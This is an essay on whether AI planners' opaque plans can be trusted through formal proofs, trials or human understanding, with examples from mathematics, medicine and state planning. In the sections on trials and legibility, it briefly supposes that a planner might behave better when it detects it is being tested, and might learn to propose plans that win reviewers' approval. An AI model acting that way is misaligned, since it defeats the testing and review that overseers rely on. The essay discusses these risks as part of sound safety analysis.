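Philosophers and mathematicians have argued about whether a machine-checked proof can replace understanding since the 1970s. The four-colour theorem states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions, which a computer then checked.

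In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what counts as a proof. Traditionally, mathematicians could survey a proof, meaning they could go through all of it. Nobody could do that with this proof, so Tymoczko concluded that people knew the theorem partly through an experiment with a computer. He compared the situation to an imaginary community on Mars, where a brilliant mathematician called Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then starts to announce results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. The others accept them, and "Simon says" becomes a form of proof.

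If people approved a superhuman planner's plans on its word, they would be trusting it as the Martians trusted Simon. Tymoczko recognised that people have better grounds for trusting a computer than the Martians had for trusting Simon, and machine-checked proofs strengthen those grounds. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust programs written for one problem, whereas a Lean kernel checks proofs of every kind. Other people can also write their own checkers and run them on the same proof, so they would not have to take Simon's word for it. The four-colour theorem has had a formal proof since 2005.

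William Thurston, a leading geometer, thought mathematicians should judge their work by how far it advances human understanding, which no checker could supply. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its correctness. As a young man, he recalled, he proved many theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers), and other mathematicians soon left the subject. He later realised that they had wanted a way of thinking more than a collection of answers. When he moved to another area of geometry, he put much more effort into teaching people his methods.

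### What mathematicians wanted after the certificate

The reaction to Alpöge's proof was much as Thurston would have predicted. Aaronson wrote that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could explain, distil and reconstruct the ideas themselves. Within two days, Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims in classical language, but does not yet prove any of them outright. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge has put the full written proof at about 60,000 pages.

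The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than Thurston in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from, so the Lean code would not qualify. This definition captures much of what mathematicians value, but it would not help engineers decide whether to rely on a prime test.

In a Mastodon post in September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described a more practical loss. His example was whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The answer would hardly change weather forecasts. Mathematicians valued the problem largely because work on it would produce new ideas, and Tao feared that an AI could solve it in a way that spoiled it as a source of further advances. A city would like to learn from its water plan but mainly needs the plan to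 supply water, so it has less reason than a mathematician to refuse a correct answer that nobody understands.

People who can read a proof may also miss its mistakes. On the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), an expert had been reading the draft for months, but within about eight hours people using AI models were reporting problems with it. The expert would clearly be safer acting on Alpöge's proof, though it is unreadable, than on Masullo's.

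### A counterexample that people understood later

People can sometimes check a result by hand and still have no idea why it is true. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, which are sums of terms such as 3*x*²*y*. It said that if such a map never sends two points that are very close together to the same place, then it never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are. In 2026, someone using the AI model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions.

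Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map in full. It sends (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The third coordinate of the result is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, so for the second starting point it is

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

and for the first it is also zero. The other two coordinates take a little longer. A further short calculation shows that the map keeps nearby points apart everywhere.

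Yet Tao says the construction looks like a massive miracle. The second calculation works only if 1,329 coefficients are all zero, but an ordinary polynomial of this size has only 120 adjustable coefficients. Others later found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it with as few unexplained coincidences as possible, though some remarkable ones remain.

In this case, people who insisted on understanding the result first would have waited only a short time, partly because the map fits in three lines and anyone could experiment with it. Nobody has managed the same for the 17-million-line Riemann proof. An organisation could put a plan on hold while experts looked for an explanation, but it would not know in advance whether they would find one quickly.

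### Proving that a plan is safe

Some researchers want AI systems to supply proofs with their plans as well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes designs with three parts. A world model describes how actions affect the world, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in the model. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of failure, for example that

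probability of breaking the specification, in the model ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is a small number that people choose.

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), Dalrymple relies on people understanding the world model and the specification, but not the plan itself. He hypothesizes that researchers can build a sufficiently accurate world model that a group of people fully understands, in the way people understand existing science, and that people can specify what would avert a catastrophe in terms they understand. Despite the similar name, this requires much more human understanding than Drexler's open agency.

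Machine-checked proofs could greatly reduce the capability lost by restricting AI systems to plans humans can understand. A planner could use any method, however obscure, as long as the plan provably met the specification. Reviewers could also study one specification carefully and apply it to thousands of plans, instead of taking a new test of their understanding for each plan.

### A proved plan that does harm

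Suppose a district takes 200 cubic metres of water a day from a tank, and the city wants the tank to last through a five-day interruption in supply. The specification contains only that condition. A planner recommends keeping 1,200 cubic metres in the tank, and proves that this is enough:

1,200 − 5 × 200 = 200

The tank would still hold 200 cubic metres after five days, so the verifier accepts the plan. But if water leaves the tank in the order it arrived, each litre now spends 1,200/200 = 6 days there. Suppose the water arrives with 0.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre, half of the chlorine disappears every two days, and the water needs at least 0.2 milligrams to keep bacteria from growing. After six days it has

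0.8 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.1

milligrams left, and people may fall ill. The proof contains no mistake. The city forgot to include water quality in the specification.

If the engineers require a minimum chlorine level, the water can spend no more than four days in the tank, which limits the tank to 800 cubic metres. A five-day reserve needs at least 1,000 cubic metres. No plan meets both conditions, so the verifier would reject every plan the planner offered. The city would have to accept a shorter reserve or add chlorine at the tank, and it could make that choice only after someone had thought of requiring a minimum chlorine level.

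The model can also be wrong. If people use 300 cubic metres a day in a heatwave, the original tank lasts four days instead of five, although the proof is still valid for a district that uses 200.

Unlike the city, mathematicians can use a proof as evidence that they wrote the formal statement correctly. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and when Buzzard wrote about it on Xena, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that an AI system had proved it. If the list left out a group, the statement would be false and have no proof. But leaving a safety condition out of a specification makes a plan easier to prove safe, because the plan has fewer conditions to meet.

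The risk that remains can be much larger than *ε*. Suppose the proof limits the chance of breaking the specification to 0.1%, there is a 3% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, and a 2% chance that the plan causes a harm the specification omits. The total risk could then be as high as

0.1% + 3% + 2% = 5.1%

A perfect proof would reduce this only to 5%, which is still well above the 2.7% threshold in the earlier break-even example.

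### What people would have to understand instead

Reviewing a specification is not necessarily easier than reviewing a plan. Siu and colleagues found that people judged formal specifications correctly less than half the time. Reviewers of a specification also have to imagine problems that the plan might have brought to mind. An engineer who reads that the tank will be fuller than before may start to wonder about stale water, but one who reads only the condition about a five-day interruption has to think of it unprompted. It would therefore make sense to show reviewers the plan as well, even if the proof is sound.

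The planner could also add a readable explanation, but someone would have to check that it matches the proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one.

Engineers could guard against forgotten conditions by requiring every quantity in the model to stay within its past range. If water had never spent more than three days in the tank, this rule would have blocked the six-day plan even if nobody had thought of bacteria. But the rule covers only quantities in the model, and it would also block plans that are good because they do something new, which may include the half-empty reservoir.

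Software developers can test how well a model matches the real system. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud division proves security properties of a Lean model of Cedar, its language for deciding who may access what, and then tests the model against the production code. The developers can run both on the same inputs and look for differences as often as they like. A city with a model of a drought has to wait for real droughts to compare the results.

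The hourly valve schedule is a good candidate for a proof because the city's engineers already understand how water moves through pipes and can say what range of pressures is safe. If a proof showed that the pressure would stay in that range for any demand the pipes could carry, it could serve much the same purpose as the mechanical stops suggested earlier. But a proof about the half-empty reservoir would depend on a model of rainfall, sediment and demand, and the engineers would find that model as hard to check as the planner's explanation.

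## Can trials replace understanding, as they do for many drugs?

A safety proof is only as reliable as the model it is based on, and a city may not have a model it trusts. The city could instead test the plan in a trial. Nobody knows how some drugs work, but doctors prescribe them because patients who took them in trials did better than patients who did not.

### How medicine came to accept results without reasons

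Before 1962, an American company had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. At hearings held by Senator Estes Kefauver, pharmacologists explained how far the typical drug study fell short of a well-controlled one. Thalidomide, a sleeping pill, gave Congress its chance to act, according to *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), a history published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors in Western Europe had prescribed the drug to women who then gave birth to thousands of malformed babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market.

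The *Drug Amendments of 1962* require "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its maker claims. The law defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that it does. The definition does not require anyone to know the drug's mechanism of action, the biological interaction that produces the effect. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a review of ways to identify mechanisms, notes that the FDA still does not require a known mechanism, although companies that understand it well can sometimes shorten or skip a phase of testing. US federal labelling rules (eCFR) require a label to state when the drug's mode of action is unknown, and the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, includes such a statement.

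Lithium has steadied the moods of people with bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure why. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s. Researchers have identified several proteins in nerve cells that these drugs act on, but don't agree on how this causes unconsciousness. Ether hardly needed a trial, because everyone in the operating theatre could see whether the patient was awake.

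Doctors can't explain how lithium and anaesthetics produce their effects, but they know a lot about using them safely. They measure the lithium in a patient's blood because a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. Anaesthetists watch breathing and blood pressure throughout an operation.

Drugs with unknown mechanisms are less common than the famous examples suggest. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) cited estimates that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body that a drug acts on) and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. They used software to predict the missing targets and confirmed most of them in the literature, leaving only 13 FDA-approved drugs without a known target. Much of the gap existed because known targets were missing from the databases. More recently,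 in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023 (8.4%), and for 12 of the 424 that the European Medicines Agency approved (2.8%). They suggest that the FDA is more willing to accept drugs whose mechanism is not fully understood.

So more than nine in ten new drugs have a known mechanism in this sense. But chemists can know which molecule a drug acts on and what that does to the body, and still be wrong about whether it will help patients.

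### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. These survivors are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppress the extra beats, so cardiologists had good reason to hope that the drugs would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began enrolling patients at 27 clinical centres in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's design record. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the details. Patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six early beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered a first phase, in which doctors looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's early beats and checked the results with a portable heart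 monitor. Only the 1,727 people whose early beats a drug had suppressed went on to the main trial, so everyone in the comparison had already responded as the theory predicted. These patients were then randomly assigned an active drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

| Outcome after an average of 10 months | Encainide or flecainide (730 people) | Placebo (725 people) |
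|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or a cardiac arrest the patient survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

People on the two drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as people on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 people on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The investigators continued with moricizine until August 1991, then stopped that part early too because of excess deaths.

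This is the strongest argument for relying on trials rather than mechanism. A cardiologist in 1987 could have done well on the kind of test proposed earlier for reviewers. They could have explained why the drugs should prevent deaths, correctly predicted that the early beats would stop, and named patients who would not benefit. Under the comprehension requirement, reasons must be true. The cardiologist's reasons for expecting fewer deaths were false, but no examiner could have known that before the trial.

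Doctors would probably not have discovered the harm in ordinary practice either. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them. Nobody could notice a difference that small, especially in patients who were already at risk of sudden death.

But if the trial had measured only early beats, the drugs would have looked like a success. The investigators had to know that survival was the result that mattered. Organisations that test an AI's plan also have to choose which result to measure, and an easily measured result, such as water pressure at the monitored junctions, may be the wrong one.

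### Accuracy or explanation?

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a general argument of this kind about medical AI in 2019. He argues that an explanation is valuable when the theory behind it is good, as in bridge-building, but that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. For a long time, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because theory implied that this would stop the cancer coming back. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that hospitals should choose AI systems mainly by how accurately they do a specified task, and use them only for tasks on which someone has tested them. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes him as saying that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of offsetting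 benefits.

Hatherley and colleagues think a preference for accurate black boxes could be just as lethal, because doctors may ignore a system they can't interpret, however accurate it is. Even when doctors use it, a better diagnosis does not guarantee better health, which also depends on what doctors and patients do next. Hatherley and colleagues are right that accuracy is not enough. But London also wanted trials that compare patients' health with and without the system, and the results of such trials would include cases where doctors ignored it. The objection weakens the case for accuracy scores more than the case for trials.

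*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an explanation can make doctors and AI more accurate together even if it only approximates the system's reasoning. Blackman reviews both sides of the debate and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case that is harder for London to answer, a neural network that estimated which patients with pneumonia would die. It rated people with asthma as lower risk than average. In the hospital records they did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have put these people in danger. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients under existing care, and that nobody had tested the system for deciding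 whom to send home. But a trial of that use could have revealed the mistake only by harming people with asthma. A doctor who could see how the model treated asthma would have caught it beforehand.

*Intellectual Debt* (2019), by the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, uses its title for what people take on when they accept an answer without trying to find the theory behind it. Zittrain's 2022 chapter of the same name gives the example of aspirin, which chemists discovered in the late nineteenth century but scientists could not explain until the late twentieth. Zittrain worries that people who don't know why something works can't tell when it will stop working, and that unexplained answers can interact as they accumulate, but does not want people to refuse life-saving drugs until they are explained. Suppose a city adopts 10 plans it does not understand. They form 45 pairs that could interfere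 with each other, and 100 plans form 4,950. Trials of each plan on its own would not cover these combinations.

The arrhythmia trial suggests that doctors can wrongly believe they understand a treatment. Doctors who prescribed aspirin knew they lacked an explanation, but those who suppressed early heartbeats thought they had one, so a list of unexplained treatments would not have warned them. A weaker reply is that machine learning never works without theory. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) argues that any method of learning from data has to rely on concepts that people bring to it. This is true of the choice of data and labels, but a hospital that knows why engineers included blood pressure may still not know why the system flagged a particular patient.

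### When a trial is informative

The arrhythmia investigators had nearly 1,500 similar patients for the two drugs they stopped. They would have learned almost nothing from treating one person who then died. They also needed the placebo group, because some people die after a heart attack whatever their doctors do. The results came within two years, early enough to change how doctors treated other patients. There were 37 more deaths on the drugs than on placebo, which is terrible, but the harm was limited to the participants because a heart drug cannot injure people who don't take it.

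The fifth condition is easy to overlook in medicine because a drug always works the same way inside a trial as outside. But an AI planner might detect that it was in a trial and produce its most careful plans only then. The people a plan affects can also behave differently while they know officials are watching. If developers then train the planner on the results, they bring back the incentive for reward hacking that MONA removes.

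Regulators already rely on evidence of how a therapy works when trials are impractical. Some genetic diseases are so rare that a therapy may suit only a few people. RAPS reports that FDA leaders wrote in a medical journal that they wanted a route to market for products "where a randomized trial is not feasible". The agency issued draft guidance in February 2026. Under that guidance, a company must identify a specific abnormality, show a clear connection between it and the disease, and design a therapy that directly targets the biological cause, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). The legal standard has not changed, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*. In October the FDA proposed another framework for therapies that help different subsets of patients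 with the same disease (Jensen, 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*).

The FDA calls this the "plausible mechanism" framework. The heart drugs also had a plausible mechanism, though a faulty gene that causes a disease is a firmer starting point than an abnormal heartbeat that only predicts death. Even so, the FDA is relying more on theory because there are too few patients for a large trial.

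### The rule of three

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. Suppose a drug seriously harms each patient with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a trial of *n* patients shows no serious harm is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. When *n* is large, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly

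*p* = 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. If none of 3,000 patients suffers serious harm, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

| Cases with no serious harm | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

(The first two rows use the exact formula, because the shortcut is poor for small numbers.)

If doctors then prescribe the drug to two million people, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 2,000 serious injuries, and the trial would not have ruled this out, so the FDA keeps collecting reports of harm after approval. The rule also assumes that somebody would recognise the harm. A few extra deaths among heart patients look like chance, so investigators need a control group to detect the increase.

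The first row of the table applies to a plan that people can carry out only once. A single success rules out only failure rates above 95%, and that evidence is far too weak for the serious decisions in the earlier break-even calculation.

The cases in a trial may also not be independent. If a hospital treats 3,000 patients during one mild winter, it has only one observation of any risk that depends on the winter, and it has not tested what happens in a severe winter.

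### Three plans

Suppose an AI planner produces three plans that nobody can explain. One is a new way to schedule appointments at a region's 60 clinics. The second is a recipe for an insulation panel that should last 50 years. The third changes how every bank in a country settles payments and how much capital it holds against losses.

| Condition | Clinic schedule | Insulation panel | Financial reform |
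|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar units | 60 clinics | Thousands of panels | One country |
| Harm stays with participants | Mostly | In the laboratory, yes | No |
| Prompt outcomes | Within weeks | After decades | Mostly in a crisis |
| Control group | Clinics on the old schedule | Existing panels | No close match |
| No response to being tested | Some | Yes | No |

The region can introduce the schedule in stages. For a month, staff run it alongside the old one without acting on it, and look for absurd bookings. Two clinics then start using it. If nothing goes wrong, the region picks 30 clinics at random to switch, and compares their waiting times, missed appointments and emergency admissions with those of the other 30. A clinic that has problems can return to the old schedule quickly.

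A trial can largely replace understanding here, but it leaves some risk. If the 30 clinics handle 3,000 urgent referrals without a dangerous delay, the rate of such delays could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the region's 50,000 urgent referrals a year would include 50 dangerous delays, so someone has to keep monitoring for them after the trial. The region should also choose which outcomes to measure and not tell the planner what they are.

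The panel seems even easier to test, because engineers can burn, soak and crush it beside an existing panel without hurting anyone. Waiting 50 years to see whether it lasts is impractical, so they use heat to age the panels faster. A common rule of thumb is that chemical ageing doubles in speed with every 10 °C rise. At 40 °C above normal temperatures, the panel would age 2⁴ = 16 times as fast, and 50 years of ageing would take about three. But this works only if heat speeds up, by the same factor, the process that eventually ruins the panel. If damp or mould does the damage, the hot panel may outlast a cool one. So the engineers need to understand how the panel decays, though they don't need to know how the AI found the recipe.

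They can also use it first in sheds, then in a few hundred homes, and only later in a million. Builders would have to accept a slow rollout, because otherwise a fault that takes 15 years to appear could be in every new house by the time anyone finds it.

The financial reform can be tested only in parts. The central bank could run the new settlement software on past payments, and a few small banks could try it. But the reform is supposed to prevent a banking crisis, which depends on how all the banks behave together under stress. A pilot at five banks could even be misleading, because nervous depositors could move their money to ordinary banks, which they couldn't do once every bank had adopted the reform. Banks would also look for ways around the new rules, and might wait until the pilot was over to do so.

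Nor would a quiet period after the reform show much. Suppose the country has a 4% chance of a banking crisis each year. If the reform does nothing, the chance of ten years without a crisis is

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%

If the reform doubles the annual risk to 8%, the chance of ten years without a crisis is still 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%. Comparisons with other countries may help a little, though their banks and laws differ. People would have to rely on their understanding of the plan, and the early-heartbeat theory shows that such understanding can be badly wrong. They could limit the harm from a mistake by starting with the parts they can reverse.

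The January vaccine reserve, which the comprehension requirement would block, looks more like the clinic schedule. A health department with 40 districts could hold back a tenth of the doses in 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare hospital admissions in the spring. Influenza spreads across district borders, which would blur the difference, and each trial would cover only one winter, so the department would need to repeat it over several years. It could eventually have good grounds to keep the reserve even if nobody knew why it helps. The city's engineers cannot run such a trial on the half-empty reservoir, because they have only one reservoir.

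## What happened when states made societies legible to planners?

People who review or test a plan work mostly from records, such as hospital admissions, water pressures and costs. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott examined what went wrong when governments relied on records like these to reorganise forests, farms and villages. Scott calls a society legible if officials can understand it from their files and maps. This is different from a plan being legible to a reviewer.

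A tax collector from the capital can't make sense of a village where families share land by custom and measure it in local units. So the collector surveys the fields, writes down one owner for each, and ignores the rest. Every government has to simplify like this. But standard arrangements are easier to record, so officials are tempted to change the village until it matches the records. They may then destroy something the village depended on, because it was never recorded.

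Official figures are also often averages. Suppose the rains start in week 1 in one district, week 5 in another and week 9 in a third. The average is week 5, but a national order to plant then would suit only the second district.

### German scientific forestry

Officials in Prussia and Saxony developed scientific forestry between about 1765 and 1800, when wood was running short and the state wanted a predictable income from timber. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour, then counted the nails they had left to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians worked out how much timber a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters could then estimate the yield of a whole forest from tables.

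Foresters then planted forests to fit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of the same age, mostly Norway spruce, in straight rows. Unskilled crews could tend these forests by following a few rules. Peasants lost the old woods' grazing, food and medicines, which the tables had not recorded.

The first crop of spruce, which could take eighty years to mature, made so much money that few foresters went back to mixed woods. The damage became obvious only after the second planting. A forestry expert whom Scott quotes estimated that production fell by 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first trees had apparently lived off nutrients the old forest had built up, and foresters had removed the dead wood that would have replaced those nutrients. Storms and pests also did more damage where all the trees were alike. Foresters later put up nest boxes for birds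 and had schoolchildren tend ant colonies to replace some of what they had cleared away.

A reviewer in 1800 could have understood the spruce plan and approved it. Nobody knew enough about forest soil to see its flaw, and a trial would have favoured spruce for eighty years. Requiring that people understand a plan doesn't block plans that are easy to understand because they leave out something important.

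Scott's evidence doesn't show that planting spruce was a mistake, even judged by timber output alone. He acknowledges that many of the woods it replaced were already in poor condition. According to Forstwirtschaft in Deutschland, a website about German forestry, mining and smelting had consumed whole forests in Saxony by about 1700. Scott gives no figures for how much timber the damaged woods would have produced. If they would have yielded 100 units and the first spruce crop yielded 150, a 25% drop from that first crop would still leave 112.5 units, more than the old woods would have produced. He also calls the worst cases *Waldsterben*, or forest death, a word Germans used mainly in the 1980s for damage they blamed on air pollution.

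Systematic management does not always exhaust the land, either. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999) asks why Scott did not start with England's agricultural revolution, in which farmers learned from experiments how to rotate crops and keep the soil productive.

### Tanzania's planned villages

When Tanzania became independent, about 11 million of its 12 million rural people lived in scattered homesteads. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to move into villages, where the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water, and they could share tractors and farm together. At first he insisted that nobody should be forced to move, although some officials used threats. In December 1973 he made village living compulsory. By 1976 the government had moved at least 5 million people, and in some places the authorities burned or demolished houses to stop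 people from going back.

In a 1970 rehearsal in the Dodoma region, planning teams had one day to plan each village, and they had even less time in the national campaign. Officials preferred to put villages along main roads, where they could easily reach them. About 60% of the new villages were on semi-arid land that was unsuitable for permanent farming. Some farmers relied on fields that flooded every year and had to leave them for poor soil on higher ground. Others lived too far from their crops to protect them from pests. Officials also told farmers to plant one crop per field, in rows, although many had grown coffee together with bananas and beans. Evidence was already accumulating that some of these mixtures were productive and good for the land.

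Nyerere followed the campaign largely through statistics. He reported that about 2 million people lived in villages in 1973, about 9 million in June 1975, and 13 million later. Officials in some regions produced part of the increase by relabelling existing settlements as planned villages. A site where lorries had just dropped a group of angry families also counted as a village. One official said he had wanted to proceed selectively but gave up because other regions were reporting faster progress.

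Scott blames villagisation for a collapse in farm production that forced Tanzania to import huge amounts of food from 1973 to 1975. Villagisation can't be the whole explanation, because the compulsory moves began only at the end of 1973, and drought also reduced harvests in those years. But a later study by Leander Schneider, summarised in Good Authority's *What can you learn from a book about a historical policy*, found that villagisation disrupted farming, contributed to a food crisis and exhausted the soil.

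Historians disagree more about why the Tanzanian government pursued villagisation. Lal (2012), in *Self-Reliance and the State*, objects that Scott treats it as one more example of a modern state trying to control its people. Lal argues that this ignores what Tanzanians believed they were doing, makes African policies look like copies of Western ones, and treats a divided government as if it were united. Lal interviewed elderly villagers in the south-east, read newspapers and local archives, and found that the policy drew on an ideal of the African extended family as well as on Chinese socialism. Officials also promised people services while telling them to rely on themselves. Lal's criticism weakens Scott's account of the government's motives more than his explanation of why so many villages failed, since planners would have needed to know about the soil whatever their motives.

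### Knowledge that people don't write down

Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge that people gain from experience. According to one legend, a Native American called Squanto told European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. This advice works in both warm valleys and cold hills, unlike a fixed date in an almanac. Factories depend on practical knowledge too. Workers can bring production almost to a halt just by following every official rule exactly.

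Some of this knowledge would be easy to record if anyone asked. A botanist could replace Squanto's advice with a soil temperature. Other knowledge is much harder to put into words. The philosopher Charles Peirce had people lift pairs of weights and say which was heavier. After long practice they could detect tiny differences, but they couldn't say what they were feeling.

Scott thinks some local knowledge is not worth keeping. Few people miss having to light fires with flint. He describes a villager, Mat Isa, who saved a mango crop by setting black ants against the red ants that were attacking it. Scott says Mat Isa would surely have used a cheap pesticide if the local shop had sold one.

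DeLong points out that the economist Friedrich Hayek had made much the same argument as Scott decades earlier. Hayek held that knowledge of local circumstances exists only in scattered and often contradictory pieces, so a central planner can never collect it all. He concluded that people on the spot should decide, and that market prices should coordinate their decisions. Scott replies that markets also simplify, because they reduce quality to a price. DeLong thinks Scott has not shown that markets destroy practical knowledge, and notes that modern companies create new forms of it, such as the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode to scan. Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, finds Scott's reasons for disagreeing with Hayek underdeveloped but in some respects compelling. *Markets and Metis* observes that the two still agree that central planning loses knowledge. An AI planner that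 relied on central records would lose it too.

### Four conditions for disaster

Scott argues that the worst disasters happen only when four conditions are met. Officials have made society legible, and they are convinced that science entitles them to redesign how people live, an attitude he calls high modernism. The state is willing and able to use force, and the people are too weak to resist it, perhaps because of a war or colonial rule.

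*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares this explanation to blaming a wildfire on dry weather, overgrown brush, strong winds and a committed arsonist. On this view, the book should have mainly criticized authoritarian government. Tanzania supports the objection, since families who could refuse to move would have stayed on land they knew how to farm. The forests count against it, because spruce would have worn out the soil under any government. But losing some timber over several generations is much less serious than losing a home and a harvest. Simplification can cause mistakes by itself, and force makes them much worse because people can't avoid them.

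### What legibility made possible

Legibility has also saved many lives. Scott's example is the Center for Disease Control in Atlanta, which used reports from a network of hospitals to identify toxic shock syndrome, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. Governments need similar records to vaccinate whole populations and pay for social welfare. Scott adds that early land reforms in Bolshevik Russia and revolutionary China relied on state simplifications and freed millions from near-serfdom. State standardisation may also have helped the Industrial Revolution, according to a Cato Unbound symposium on Scott's work.

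Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang (2017) estimated how much states know about their citizens by checking the ages in census records. People who don't know an exact age tend to give a round number, such as 30 or 40. About a tenth of ages should end in zero, so if a quarter do, the state probably has poor information. According to Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, a set of study notes on their paper, they argue that legibility helps states stop people from using public services without paying for them. Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer likewise found, in *No taxation without informational foundation*, that accurate information helps states raise taxes. They compared many countries and studied Argentina and Chile in detail.

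The benefits of legibility depend on who governs. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), a study of the land register that France created under Napoleon, argues that a register may affect revenue only at the local level when politics is unstable. Good records can also help a government commit murder. In May 1941, during the Nazi occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. The Nazis used it, along with lists of names, to round people up, and eventually deported 65,000 of the city's Jews.

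### Simplifying the world or simplifying the plan

A comprehension requirement restricts plans, whereas Scott's officials changed the world to suit their planning. If reviewers reject an opaque plan for a forest, they lose any benefit it would have brought, which is the capability cost, but the forest stays as it is.

This difference shrinks if planners learn what reviewers will approve. A planner can make a plan understandable by explaining a complicated forest well, or by proposing a simpler forest. Suppose an AI could manage a mixed forest tree by tree, for reasons no forester could follow. If its developers reward it for getting plans approved, it may learn to propose rows of spruce instead. Reviewers should therefore ask what a plan would remove or standardise, and whether it would do so mainly to make the plan easier to explain.

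The requirement could also lead reviewers to repeat the officials' mistake of dismissing methods that nobody could justify to them. In the Shire Valley in colonial Malawi, officials ordered farmers to build ridges to prevent soil erosion, and the farmers resisted. Later research supported the farmers, finding that ridges in that sandy soil led to larger gullies in the rainy season, then dried out and encouraged white ants to attack the roots. Many farming methods work even though the farmers using them don't know the chemistry. Keeping a reservoir half empty might likewise work for reasons nobody can yet explain.

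But farmers had tried their methods for years on their own land, and their families suffered from any mistakes. An AI planner's advice about a reservoir has not been tested in this way.

If the main danger is that reviewers will reject good ideas because nobody can write down the reasons for them, specialists should review the plan. They would need enough experience to learn from the planner's examples, as the chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves.

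### When the planner is the one missing something

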